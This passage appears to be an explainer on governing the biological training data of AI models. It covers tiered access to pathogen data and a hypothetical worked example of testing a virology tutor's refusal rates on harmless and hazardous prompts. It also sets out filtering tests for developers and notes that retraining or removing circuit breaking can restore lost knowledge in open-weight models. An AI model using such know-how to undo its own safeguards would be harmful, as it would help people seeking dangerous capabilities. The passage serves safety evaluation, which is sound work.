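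| 4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment and could take out only results that had been checked. They could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

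Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The levels assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities, which the team acknowledges is untested. If models can learn the same things from sequences alone, the levels will need revising.

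The proposal covers only newly created data, so the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo their own filters would stay online. It could be more effective for future data, because anyone who wants to retrain a filtered model has to obtain the missing material. It offers little guidance on textbooks or old papers, so a developer building a text corpus would still have to decide how to handle those.

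Recent US policy focuses more on experiments than on training data. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a policy dated July 20, 2026, that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The article describes duties for researchers, their institutions and funding agencies. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes new biosafety rules for research with biohazards and is open for comments until October 19. Such policies could reduce how much hazardous data laboratories produce, and so limit what future models can learn.

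Data governance is also part of a wider policy debate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses it separately from the governance of AI models and includes an appendix of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI. A developer should check current law wherever it operates before choosing a corpus.

### The university group's decision

The university group has little reason to remove anything from its textbooks, because students need the virology chapters and anyone can borrow the same books from a library. A student login is enough to control access to the tutor, and requiring biosafety certificates would keep out the undergraduates it is meant for.

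The group must decide whether the trained tutor is fit to release, and it should set the pass marks before training. For instance, it might require that the tutor gain at least five points on the course exam, that it refuse no more than 3% of harmless virology questions, and that its refusal rate on hazardous prompts fall by no more than three percentage points. Suppose the group tests the tutor on 300 harmless questions and 300 hazardous prompts and gets these results.

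| | Original chat model | First tutor | Tutor retrained with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course exam, correct | 61% | 70% | 69% |
| Harmless virology questions refused | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Hazardous prompts refused | 92% | 84% | 91% |
| Refusal selectivity | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first tutor has the best exam score and the best selectivity, but it fails because it answers 48 of the 300 hazardous prompts, twice the original model's 24. Adding safety examples to the training data lowers the exam score by one point and reduces the number of hazardous prompts answered to 27. The remaining difference of three prompts could easily be chance. The group should still read every reply to a prompt that the original refused and the new tutor answered, because one detailed answer could matter more than several vague ones.

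The retrained tutor passes if the results hold over several replies to each prompt at the settings students will use. The group should also ask it about facts that the textbooks don't cover and count how often it invents an answer. A tutor that gives confident false answers in an immunology course isn't ready, even if its refusals are perfect.

If the group wants to publish the tutor's weights, it should consider what the tutor adds to the chat model it was built from, which anyone can already download. Comparing the tutor with a copy trained on plant textbooks would help answer that. If the tutor scores clearly higher on WMDP-Bio, the group should have a biosecurity specialist review the questions it newly answers correctly before deciding.

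### The developer's decision

The developer has to choose its training data before it has a finished model to test. A reasonable initial choice depends on whether the developer will publish the model's weights.

| Kind of text | Public weights | Private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and ordinary virology | Keep | Keep |
| Dual-use papers with many legitimate readers | Keep, unless tests show that the model would give real help with misuse | Keep, with refusals for the public and access for verified scientists |
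| The few papers that experts consider most hazardous | Remove | Remove, or hold in a database for trusted scientists |

Developers are most likely to disagree about the middle row. They have little reason to remove those papers if a small model adds nothing to what a search engine provides. The reason is much stronger for a model that can guide a trained biologist through a difficult problem, and nobody can take that model back once its weights are public.

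Before training the full model, the developer can train smaller models on filtered and unfiltered data and compare them. The limits below are examples. The developer should choose its own and write them down before seeing any results.

| Test of the filtered model | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, with answer options hidden | Keeps less than 20% of the unfiltered model's score above chance |
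| Ordinary virology, scored separately | No more than three points below the unfiltered model |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text, including biology textbooks | Recovers almost none of the gap on facts missing from that text |
| Training on the missing subject | Recovers less than half of the gap within a budget that matches the expected threat |
| Hazardous passages in the prompt | People with the passages and the model do little better than people with the passages alone |
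| Refusals, after identical refusal training | Refuses harmless virology questions no more often than the unfiltered model |

Each failure calls for a different response. If the model gets worse at ordinary virology, the developer can improve the classifier or replace the lost text with similar harmless papers. If the missing knowledge returns within the budget, filtering alone isn't enough to justify publishing the weights, and the developer should keep them private or leave out more material and test again. If the model fails when it is given the relevant passages, the problem is harder to fix in an open model, because users can remove circuit breaking.

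The finished model has to pass the same tests, because results from small models may not carry over to a larger one. The developer probably won't have a full-size unfiltered copy for comparison, so it may have to estimate that copy's scores from the smaller pairs of filtered and unfiltered models.

If the weights stay private, the developer should also test the service that customers will use, including any classifiers outside the model. For members of the public, the service should refuse the hazardous prompts and answer medical licensing exam questions normally. A verified virologist should get useful answers to dual-use questions, and a researcher whose country issues no biosafety certificate should have a workable way to apply for access. The developer should repeat these checks after every change to a classifier, since the change can suddenly make the service refuse exam questions even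 if the model's weights stay the same.

When the developer releases the model, it should publish the categories it removed, the share of documents affected and the test results for both the filtered and unfiltered models. It can give the keyword list and the most sensitive test questions to an outside reviewer instead of publishing them.
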